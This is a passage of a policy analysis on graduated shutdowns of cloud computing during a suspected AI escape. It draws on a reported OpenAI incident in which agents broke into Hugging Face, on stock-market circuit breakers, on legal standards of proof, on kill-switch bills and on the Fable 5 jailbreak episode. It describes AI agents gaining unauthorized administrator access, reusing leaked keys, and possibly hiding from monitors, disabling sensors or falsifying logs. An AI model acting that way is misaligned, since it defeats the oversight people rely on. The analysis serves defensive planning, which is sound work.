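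Circuit breakers also have to cope with sabotage. Gruetzemacher wants them to disconnect systems by default if the breaker is tampered with. This would prevent an AI from disabling the breaker to keep running. But it would also let a human attacker cause an outage by damaging the breaker, so the default is safer for a group of AI agents than for a region with hospitals.

### OpenAI's pause after July 2026

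OpenAI carried out a small graduated halt after the break-in at Hugging Face. On July 20, after linking OpenAI's agents to the attack, staff blocked the cybersecurity test the agents had been taking. They also cut off outside network access for the research sandboxes, the isolated computers where agents run code. By July 23, according to OpenAI, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. On July 29 they found another version from that family in light use and shut it down too.

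The halt extended to models that had not taken part. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads, such as training runs or tests, could resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

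For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it intended to release. In early August, tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

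OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until August 28. On September 1, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Normal development therefore resumed within weeks, although OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

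OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but published no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported outside experts' estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. Work on customer products continued throughout, so OpenAI itself bore most of the cost.

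An authority dealing with shared infrastructure would lack several of OpenAI's advantages. OpenAI controlled the models, could identify most of the work they were doing, and needed nobody's permission to stop it. Even so, its staff took six days after the reported shutdown to find the remaining version. OpenAI also judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough, while it had a product to release. In a public scheme, someone with no financial interest in reopening would need to decide when to restart.

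### When it is safe to restart

OpenAI's earlier restart, on July 7, shows the risk of fixing particular flaws without changing the behavior that led agents to look for them. Staff had removed a shared credential and blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator access, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

A threat can also return even if the agents that first caused it never run again, because other agents can use what they left behind. On July 19, agents using a different model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a storage area, and used them to regain administrator access.

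Before ending safe mode, investigators should be able to explain how the AI gained access and why it behaved as it did. They should also replace any passwords and keys it could have copied, and search for any programs it left behind. If the same activity returned, the affected systems would go back to a stricter step.

Someone also has to be responsible for approving a restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Without such rules in a public emergency, a cloud provider might reopen under pressure from customers, or stay closed because no official wanted to take the blame.

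A false alarm makes these conditions hard to satisfy, since there is no break-in to explain and no program to remove. To avoid an endless search, an authority could set a list of checks in advance. If the checks found nothing, systems would return in safe mode, with caps on new servers and outgoing data still in place for several weeks. A well-hidden AI might pass the checks, but it would then have to work slowly under close monitoring. Hospitals could regain access to patients' records early in this process, before their software was fully restored.

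### What stock-market halts show

Stock exchanges have used graduated halts for decades, so researchers can measure how the halts work. US exchanges adopted them in 1988, after share prices fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. Under the current rules, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below its previous close. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

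The index reached the 7% trigger four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The exchanges and several trading firms reviewed the resulting halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021).

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
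| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

More than 9,000 stocks and funds promptly stopped trading, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Prices fell further after all four halts, but the decline never reached the 13% that would have triggered another. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

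Its members were judging their own rules, and prices might have steadied without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group to separate the effect of the halts from other changes. It reports that prices swung more widely right after trading resumed, but trading volume rose and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. This is moderately good evidence that the halts helped.

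China's experience was much worse. On January 1, 2016, regulators introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On January 4, the index reached the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% trigger at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached both before 10 a.m., and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule the next day.

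Economists suspect that an approaching trading halt can speed up the fall that triggers it, because investors hurry to sell while they still can. They call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) modeled a market with a circuit breaker and found that price swings grow sharply near the trigger, making a halt more likely. Its analysis of market data supported the model.

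Evidence from China partly supports this. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a trigger, although ordinary volatility did not increase. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without circuit breakers, when the index also moved far enough to have triggered one. But the scheme lasted only four trading days, so it provides little evidence of how investors would have behaved once they were used to it.

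Evidence from the United States is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the 2020 halts rather than rush to sell. The Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13% and drew no conclusion about 20%. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% trigger, but cited the New York Stock Exchange's report that the market steadied near that level on three of the four days.

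The spacing of the triggers may explain part of the difference. China's were only two percentage points apart, and the higher one closed the market for the day, so investors who had just been through a short halt had good reason to sell before a long one. The United States had a similar problem on October 27, 1997, when prices hit the next trigger 24 minutes after a 30-minute halt ended, and the market closed early. US exchanges moved their triggers further apart the following year.

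If companies expected a suspension to close a cloud region, they might rush to move their work elsewhere, which could overload other regions and make it harder to spot an AI doing the same thing. Officials could reduce the incentive to rush by leaving a wide gap between the conditions for throttling and those for a shutdown. A less predictable trigger might also help. In theory, according to *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trading halt that depends on volatility draws prices toward its trigger less strongly than one set at a fixed price.

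Operators would also need practice. The systems that distribute US stock data test the market-wide halts four times a year, and the fastest reopening in March 2020 came after the fourth halt. But staff at the futures exchange CME stopped trading manually, about a minute after the stock exchanges, and about 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime. If one cloud provider acted later than another, an AI could use the delay to move to the slower one.

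The comparison with stock markets has limits. Exchanges can watch an index that updates every second, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close an AI is to escaping control. A 15-minute trading halt leaves banks and hospitals running, while even a brief shutdown of a cloud region would be expensive because restarting is slow. That cost is a strong reason to prefer early steps that leave the machines on.

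### How partial steps could fail

A partial step might warn an adversary. An AI that notices a new cap on outgoing data could infer that people are looking for it, and hide. Suppose throttling in the earlier example makes the AI so cautious that the second signal appears in only 20% of real cases instead of 80%. The value of throttling and waiting then falls from $42.8 billion to about $7.7 billion, far below the $34.7 billion from suspending immediately.

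Officials can reduce this danger but probably not remove it. They could start with closer monitoring, which an AI may not notice, and prepare the next step before imposing any limits. Providers could also throttle accounts occasionally as a routine test, so that a cap would not necessarily indicate suspicion. However, the tests would inconvenience customers, and an AI that could read its operators' messages could identify which caps were tests. If investigators have good evidence that an AI is watching them, there is a strong case for skipping the mild steps.

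Partial steps might also miss copies of the AI. Gruetzemacher cautions that closing data centers works only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities control, which they must check. Isolating suspect sites requires a correct list of them, and even OpenAI did not have one for its own models until July 29. Supporters can reply that throttling needs no list because it applies everywhere. A full cloud suspension would also miss copies on personal computers, so the objection applies to drastic measures too. It is most serious when an authority takes the isolation of a few sites as proof that it has contained the AI.

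One danger is that officials get into the habit of ordering partial steps, such as another week of throttling, and may never face the decision to suspend. OpenAI's decisions in June and early July to continue or resume its tests could each look reasonable alone, but together they left the agents free to attack another company.

The best protection is to decide at the start what would justify a stricter step, what would justify lifting the restrictions, and when officials must choose. Officials in the 1976 swine flu program had no such plan. The plan would also have to specify what happens if investigators are still uncertain at the deadline, since a deadline would not make the evidence clearer.

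Software could enforce some of those deadlines. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. A cloud provider could reasonably apply the same rule to throttling, since a mistaken cap does limited damage and staff can remove it quickly. If the rule also applied to a national suspension, hospitals could shut down because officials did not answer an alert in time.

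## How much proof a suspension should require

A plan that moves from throttling to shutdown needs a rule for how convincing the evidence must be at each step. As of late 2026, two rules for halting AI were almost opposites. OpenAI expects its staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can show that the alarm is false. A bill in the US Congress would let officials order a shutdown only after determining that a serious incident had happened. Neither rule covers shared infrastructure, but an authority suspending it would also have to decide whether to act before a threat is confirmed.

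### Standards and burdens of proof

A standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before an authority may act. US law has five common ones. For a 1982 article, the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to express such standards as probabilities. Their answers varied widely, so the percentages here are rough averages, except the one for the preponderance standard, which is defined as more than 50%.

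| Standard | Typical use | Rough probability | Harm averted, as a multiple of cost, that would make this the right threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | 30% | 3.3 |
| Probable cause | An arrest | 45% | 2.2 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil lawsuits | Over 50% | 2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital | 75% | 1.3 |
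| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A criminal conviction | 90% | 1.1 |

The last column applies the cost-loss rule. For example, reasonable suspicion is the right threshold if a suspension would avert losses of about 3.3 times its cost when the threat is real. In the earlier invented example, a $50 billion suspension would avert $9 trillion in losses, or 180 times its cost, so the right threshold is about 0.56%. Every legal standard is far stricter. Even after two independent signals had raised the probability of a real threat to 16%, officials would fall short of reasonable suspicion and could not suspend computing, although the expected benefit would be almost 29 times the cost.

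Lawyers would object that reasonable suspicion isn't a percentage. To stop someone, a police officer needs specific facts about that person, not just crime statistics for the neighborhood. That requirement is worth borrowing because it would exclude rumors and general fears about AI but still let an authority act at a probability well below 30%.

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose investigators find an unfamiliar program on rented servers and cannot tell whether it is an escaped AI or a customer's badly documented software. The servers stay on if the burden is on those who want to suspend, and are shut down if it is on their opponents. In an emergency, the burden may matter more than the standard of proof, because many alarms will still be unresolved when officials have to choose.

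A rule also has to specify what officials must prove. They can prove that an agent is running on stolen accounts much more easily than they can prove that it will cause a catastrophe. A law could require clear and convincing evidence of the stolen accounts, then let officials act even if only one in 50 such cases would have become serious. This would give hospitals and cloud providers some protection against suspensions based on guesswork, and officials would not have to wait until they were sure a catastrophe was coming.

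### Whether greater danger justifies weaker proof

Under the cost-loss rule, doubling the possible loss halves the probability of a threat needed to justify a suspension. Most people already accept this reasoning when they would empty a theater over a faint smell of smoke but wouldn't cancel a picnic over it.

Nobody can check an estimate of the worst that an escaped AI might do, so an official could justify acting on thin evidence by describing a worse disaster, as in Pascal's mugging. Requiring a fixed minimum probability of a real threat would prevent this. A legislature could set the minimum by deciding how many needless suspensions it would accept for each justified one. If it accepted ten, officials could not suspend computing unless the probability was at least one in 11, or about 9%.

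In the invented example, that minimum would rule out suspending on the first alarm, when the probability is 0.94%, but allow it after the second signal. If the second signal takes 36 hours and the AI has a 2% chance each hour of moving beyond reach, the expected net benefit per alarm falls from $34.7 billion to $30.4 billion, but the number of suspensions for each real threat falls from about 106 to five. That tradeoff looks worthwhile, especially since $L$ is so uncertain.

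The minimum would work very badly against a faster AI. At a 10% chance each hour, a suspension after 36 hours would avert so little that the authority would give up the entire $34.7 billion. The minimum should therefore apply to broad suspensions but not to throttling, which officials could still start on the first alarm.

There is a stronger case for demanding more proof as a suspension gets broader or longer, because people can estimate its cost. If a suspension would still avert $9 trillion in losses, the ranges calculated earlier imply that the cheapest one-day halt to AI chips is worthwhile at a probability of about 0.01%. The most expensive week without the general cloud requires 3.3%, about 300 times as much. This comparison makes the narrow halt look better than it is, since an AI might survive on ordinary servers, but the difference in cost is large enough to justify separate standards.

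US courts already require stronger evidence for longer restrictions on people and their property. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that 90 minutes was too long for officers to hold a traveler's luggage on reasonable suspicion alone. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), it required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. A suspension could follow the same pattern, with specific evidence of an escaped agent justifying the first few hours and much stronger evidence required for a second day.

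Supporters of early suspension would reply that the higher standard helps an AI that hides well, since officials who failed to find it would have to reopen the data centers. Restarting in safe mode when officials cannot meet the standard would partly answer this objection.

If nobody sets the higher standard of proof beforehand, people who are losing money will press for one during the emergency. After the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, authorities closed much of Europe's airspace, following guidance that aircraft should avoid all volcanic ash. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights over roughly a week and lost an estimated $1.7 billion in revenue. They lobbied to reopen the airspace and flew test flights. British regulators then agreed with manufacturers on a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic meter of air, and in May they allowed flights at up to 4 milligrams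 under certain conditions.

The new limits were not necessarily reckless. Economic pressure made manufacturers specify how much ash their engines could tolerate, which they could have done years earlier. But regulators had to set a safety threshold while airlines were losing money every day. Cloud providers would put similar pressure on officials, who would have no manufacturer to tell them how much escaped AI was safe.

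### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI published its rule in August 2026. Detectors continuously examine a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which Forlini describes as the training run or evaluation.

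Under the rule, a "likely" violation is enough to start the countdown, but dismissing the concern takes conclusive evidence. The burden of proof is on people who want to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause.

On July 19, 2026, a 30-minute limit would have brought the pause forward by about five hours. The rule restrains only people who are unsure, so it might not have helped in June, when staff looked into an alert and wrongly decided that the run could continue.

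OpenAI can apply such a strict rule because a pause does little harm compared with another break-in, and OpenAI itself bears most of the harm from a pause. Hospitals, for example, do not lose their records when OpenAI stops a run. The required monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's existing models. For Astra, it covers any use with tools.

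The same rule would be unworkable for a cloud region. A provider would have half an hour to prove that no escaped AI was on any of its customers' virtual machines. It could rarely do so, and almost every serious alert would close the region. With the invented detector, the region would close about 106 times for each real threat. The rule is much better suited to a single suspicious account, because the provider can examine a few machines and pausing them affects one customer. If that customer is a hospital, a cap on outgoing data would be safer than a full pause.

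### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) starts from the opposite position, since a system keeps running until the government has determined that something has gone wrong. In the sponsor's draft of July 13, the secretary of homeland security may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary must first consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Any of these would count as an incident if it happened outside structured testing:

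1. An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include removing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own model files.

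Officials would not have to wait for a disaster to satisfy "has occurred," because only the second trigger requires any harm. They could act against a system that had hidden one action from a monitor, before anyone was hurt. The fourth trigger is broader still, because it requires neither harm nor any difficulty in regaining control. It could cover behavior that a developer would correct within hours. Loss of control is therefore much easier to prove under the bill's definition than under the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

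The draft specifies what officials must determine, but not how convincing their evidence must be. One secretary might act on a single suspicious log entry while another waits for a full investigation, and both could claim to have followed the law. The draft mentions a lower threshold, "credible risk," for graduated measures such as throttling, but it only requires the secretary to consider making companies have such measures ready. It doesn't clearly let officials order them before an incident occurs. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a wider power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm," which could include a system that has done nothing wrong.

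Any action the secretary orders, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This requirement does not mention the harm that the order itself would do. The secretary must consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure only when writing rules for companies. A court might decide that proportionality includes harm to users, but a law on mass suspension should make this explicit, since that harm is the main argument against acting.

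A company has 48 hours to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary then has five days to rule, and if no answer comes by then, the petition counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. A company that takes the full 48 hours to petition might wait a week for an answer from the department that shut it down, and a week-long suspension could end before a judge had looked at the evidence.

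These steps in effect shift the burden of proof to the company. The government must make a determination before it acts, but afterward the company must persuade officials to change their minds. The order has no expiry date, and only the company subject to it may petition, so a clinic that relied on the model could not. The bill does not mention compensation. It does require the company to preserve the model and the records of its activity, which would help investigators find out whether the alarm was false.

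The bill might not have applied to the break-in that preceded it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes structured testing. The government could argue that a test ends once the agents leave their controlled environment. The draft defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing."

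Officials would also have needed to know whose AI it was, because an order must go to a particular company. OpenAI did not link its agents to Hugging Face until July 20, a week after the attack ended. The most likely reason for a mass suspension is an escaped agent of unknown origin on rented servers, and in that case the bill would give officials nobody to send an order to.

### The rival bills

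Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned his own kill switch bill in September, but *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote.

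The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains more developed standards. Its July text would let the secretary of commerce restrict an advanced model because of what it might do.

| | AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must determine | A covered incident has occurred | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Proof needed for a first order | A determination, with no stated level of evidence | A preliminary determination |
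| How long that order lasts | No stated limit | Up to 45 days |
| Proof needed to continue | None stated | A written finding with its factual basis, good for 90 days; each renewal needs a new finding |
| Burden when the company challenges the order | Not stated, but silence counts as refusal | On the secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" |
| Grounds on which a court may overturn the order | Not stated | The final order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |

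The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The possible harm must therefore be greater than under the Kill Switch Act's second trigger, but it need not have happened. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that companies would have to report some incidents that had harmed nobody, such as a loss of control, while the government could act only on large events. This division is reasonable because reporting takes little effort, and officials would learn from the reports how often small incidents become large ones.

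The FRONTIER Act requires more evidence the longer a restriction lasts, and each order must state what would end the restriction. The secretary could not keep issuing provisional orders on the same facts. But the time limits are meant for a single model. A 45-day closure of cloud regions would last more than six times as long as the week-long shutdown that might cost $300 billion, and until it ended, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Limits for shared infrastructure would have to be set in hours or days.

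The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. Officials could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, as they did with the export-control order of June 2026.

Rep. Lori Trahan announced a revised version of the bill in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the secretary of commerce order emergency halts almost as soon as it became law, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. That puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start, because a model stays off the market if the evidence about its safety is inconclusive. This is easier to justify for a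 new product than for a cloud region that hospitals already depend on. As of December 4, 2026, none of these bills was law.

### What officials wanted to know in RAND's exercises

Written rules do not show how people would use evidence in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises, each about two hours long, that RAND ran over a two-month period starting in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to the president, while a facilitator played the national security advisor.

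In the first part of the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set one week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world. Some had begun taking over factories.

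| Participants | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Participants' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time, so participants thought it very important to identify the attacker quickly.

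Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them the other way, toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In legal terms, they would accept a lower standard of proof when they expected the harm to grow. That is consistent with the cost-loss rule, but it also means that an attacker could provoke a broad shutdown by hinting at a second strike.

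They looked for steps that would be worthwhile whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. An authority with good evidence of an attack could take these steps without proof that an AI was behind it. Isolating a data center could still be regrettable, however, because a hospital with records there would lose access to them even if the attacker turned out to be working from somewhere else.

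Participants in all four exercises doubted that the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and other computer-controlled equipment on a wide scale. They asked which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to unplug first, and what the side effects would be, but nobody could answer well. A high standard of proof would not have solved that problem, because officials who were certain of the threat would still not have known what to switch off.

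The exercises are better evidence of what officials would ask than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and no one risked losing a job or a patient through a bad decision. The designers deliberately emphasized loss of control. People had already died when the game began, and the AI threat always proved real. A version in which the second briefing revealed a false alarm would show more about how participants weighed a needless shutdown.

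### Why a second kind of sensor matters

Officers watching for nuclear attack have faced false alarms with only minutes to decide. On November 9, 1979, displays at several US command centers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Their agreement was weak evidence of an attack, because they all drew on the same computer system, which data from a simulated attack had entered. Fighter planes took off before officers had resolved the alarm. But the radars and satellites that would have detected real missiles showed none, and within minutes the officers concluded that there was no attack.

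On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radar never confirmed the launches. The satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm. Petrov had to decide before radar could have shown whether missiles were coming, and he later said he had never been completely sure.

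To guard against such errors, the US military uses dual phenomenology, which means that a warning should come from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. Reflected sunlight can register as a rocket engine on an infrared satellite, but it cannot produce a radar echo. A second satellite of the same design could give the same false reading, so its detection would raise the likelihood ratio much less than a radar detection would.

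Cloud providers that share monitoring software could all report the same false alarm, as the displays did in 1979. Evidence with a different origin, such as a network operator's traffic measurements or a data center's electricity meters, would better confirm that an AI had escaped. An agent with administrator access might falsify a server's logs, but it would find it harder to change a meter that was not connected to the server. Neither traffic nor power data is strong evidence alone, since a customer training an ordinary model also uses a lot of power.

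Officials can use nuclear warning as a guide to the kind of evidence they need, but not to the amount, because a missile launched in error cannot be recalled, while most suspended computers can be restarted. They could therefore reasonably throttle accounts on one kind of evidence and require a second kind before shutting down whole regions.

A strict requirement for two sensors would also block some justified suspensions. In the invented example, it would miss one real threat in five, and an AI could increase that share by disabling a sensor. Officials could count the unexplained loss of a sensor during an alarm as evidence of a threat, although ordinary faults and overloaded networks would sometimes cause such losses too.

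## Whose warnings are believed

Officials would rarely see signs of an escaped AI themselves. They would hear about them from a company, an agency or an employee, and would have to judge the source before judging the threat. The best recent example is from June 2026, when the US government acted against two of Anthropic's AI models about a day after a warning from Amazon.

### What makes a warning credible

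Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of research on floods, hurricanes, chemical spills and other emergencies in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990). People who hear a warning usually look for confirmation from neighbors, other channels and their surroundings before they act. They are more likely to believe a warning that is specific and consistent, reaches them through several channels, and comes from a source they consider knowledgeable. No source is credible to everybody, so Mileti and Sorensen favored warnings that scientists, officials and well-known organizations issue together. Most of this research concerns households, but a cloud provider would presumably also want confirmation before it shut down a region's data centers.

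Nobody has a record of detecting a real loss of control over an AI, so officials would have to judge a source by its record on related problems, such as how many of a security firm's past break-in reports proved correct. But a firm that is good at recognizing human hackers may misread an AI agent.

The source's interests also affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose officials put the chance of a real threat at 2% before anyone warns them. A rival that would profit from a shutdown might raise the alarm in 90% of real cases and 30% of harmless ones. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to only about 6%. A developer has strong reasons to hide the escape of its own model, so it might speak up in 60% of real cases but only 1% of harmless ones. Its warning has a ratio of 60, which raises the probability to about 55%. These figures are invented, but they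 show that a source that stays silent about more real threats can still give more convincing warnings if it rarely raises false alarms.

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled an informed sender who can make any claim without penalty. As the sender's interests move further from the listener's, the listener can believe only vaguer messages, and eventually learns nothing. Evidence that the listener can check avoids this problem. For example, a rival's motives hardly matter if it hands over a copy of the suspicious program and the address of the server running it.

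Sources can also make themselves more credible by accepting a loss if they are wrong. According to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a signal is informative if it is harder to send for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show. In 1981, two American government scientists predicted a huge earthquake off Peru, which frightened people in Lima. John Filson of the US Geological Survey, which doubted the prediction, flew to Lima to be there on the predicted date, and no earthquake came. Someone who secretly expected one would have been much less willing to go.

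Fining sources for false warnings would work badly, however. Suppose a source gains *G* if officials suspend computing and pays a fine *F* if the alarm proves false. If the source thinks the probability of a real threat is *p*, it expects to profit from warning when *G* > (1 − *p*) × *F*. With a gain of $10 million and a fine of $100 million, a selfish rival would warn only if it was more than 90% sure. An employee with nothing to gain would expect to lose money at any probability below 100%, so the fine would deter the employee more than the rival. Both might keep quiet about a threat with a probability of 16%, which in the earlier example was easily enough to justify a suspension. Penalties for lying or hiding an interest would be better, since they spare honest mistakes.

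### Who raised the alarm about Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two versions of one model. Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general use, so it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. On June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

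*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other companies' advanced models were also a concern. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

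Amazon had reasons both to report the flaw and to keep quiet about it. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it risked its own money by reporting the flaw, which makes the warning more believable. But Amazon also develops competing AI models, and as a large cloud provider it has many customers whom hackers might attack. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which does not name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether those companies competed with Anthropic or had evidence that did not come from Amazon.

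Officials already distrusted Anthropic. They were in a dispute with the company over military uses of its AI, and they had learned that about 50 organizations outside the government's approved list of 111 had received access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when asked, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. The National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to the Washington Post. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

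### What the government's letter left out

An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that they did not describe. An administration official said officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone that night.

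According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The letter did cite legal authority, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies as a power to control emerging technologies and a power to require licenses where foreign military intelligence might obtain an item. The law firm thought public reports gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that power against foreign nationals of every country.

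The restrictions applied "until further notice" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Six days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the missing technical evaluations, the names of the evaluators and the conditions for lifting the controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability, the main point on which the two sides disagreed.

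### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side in public. He said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

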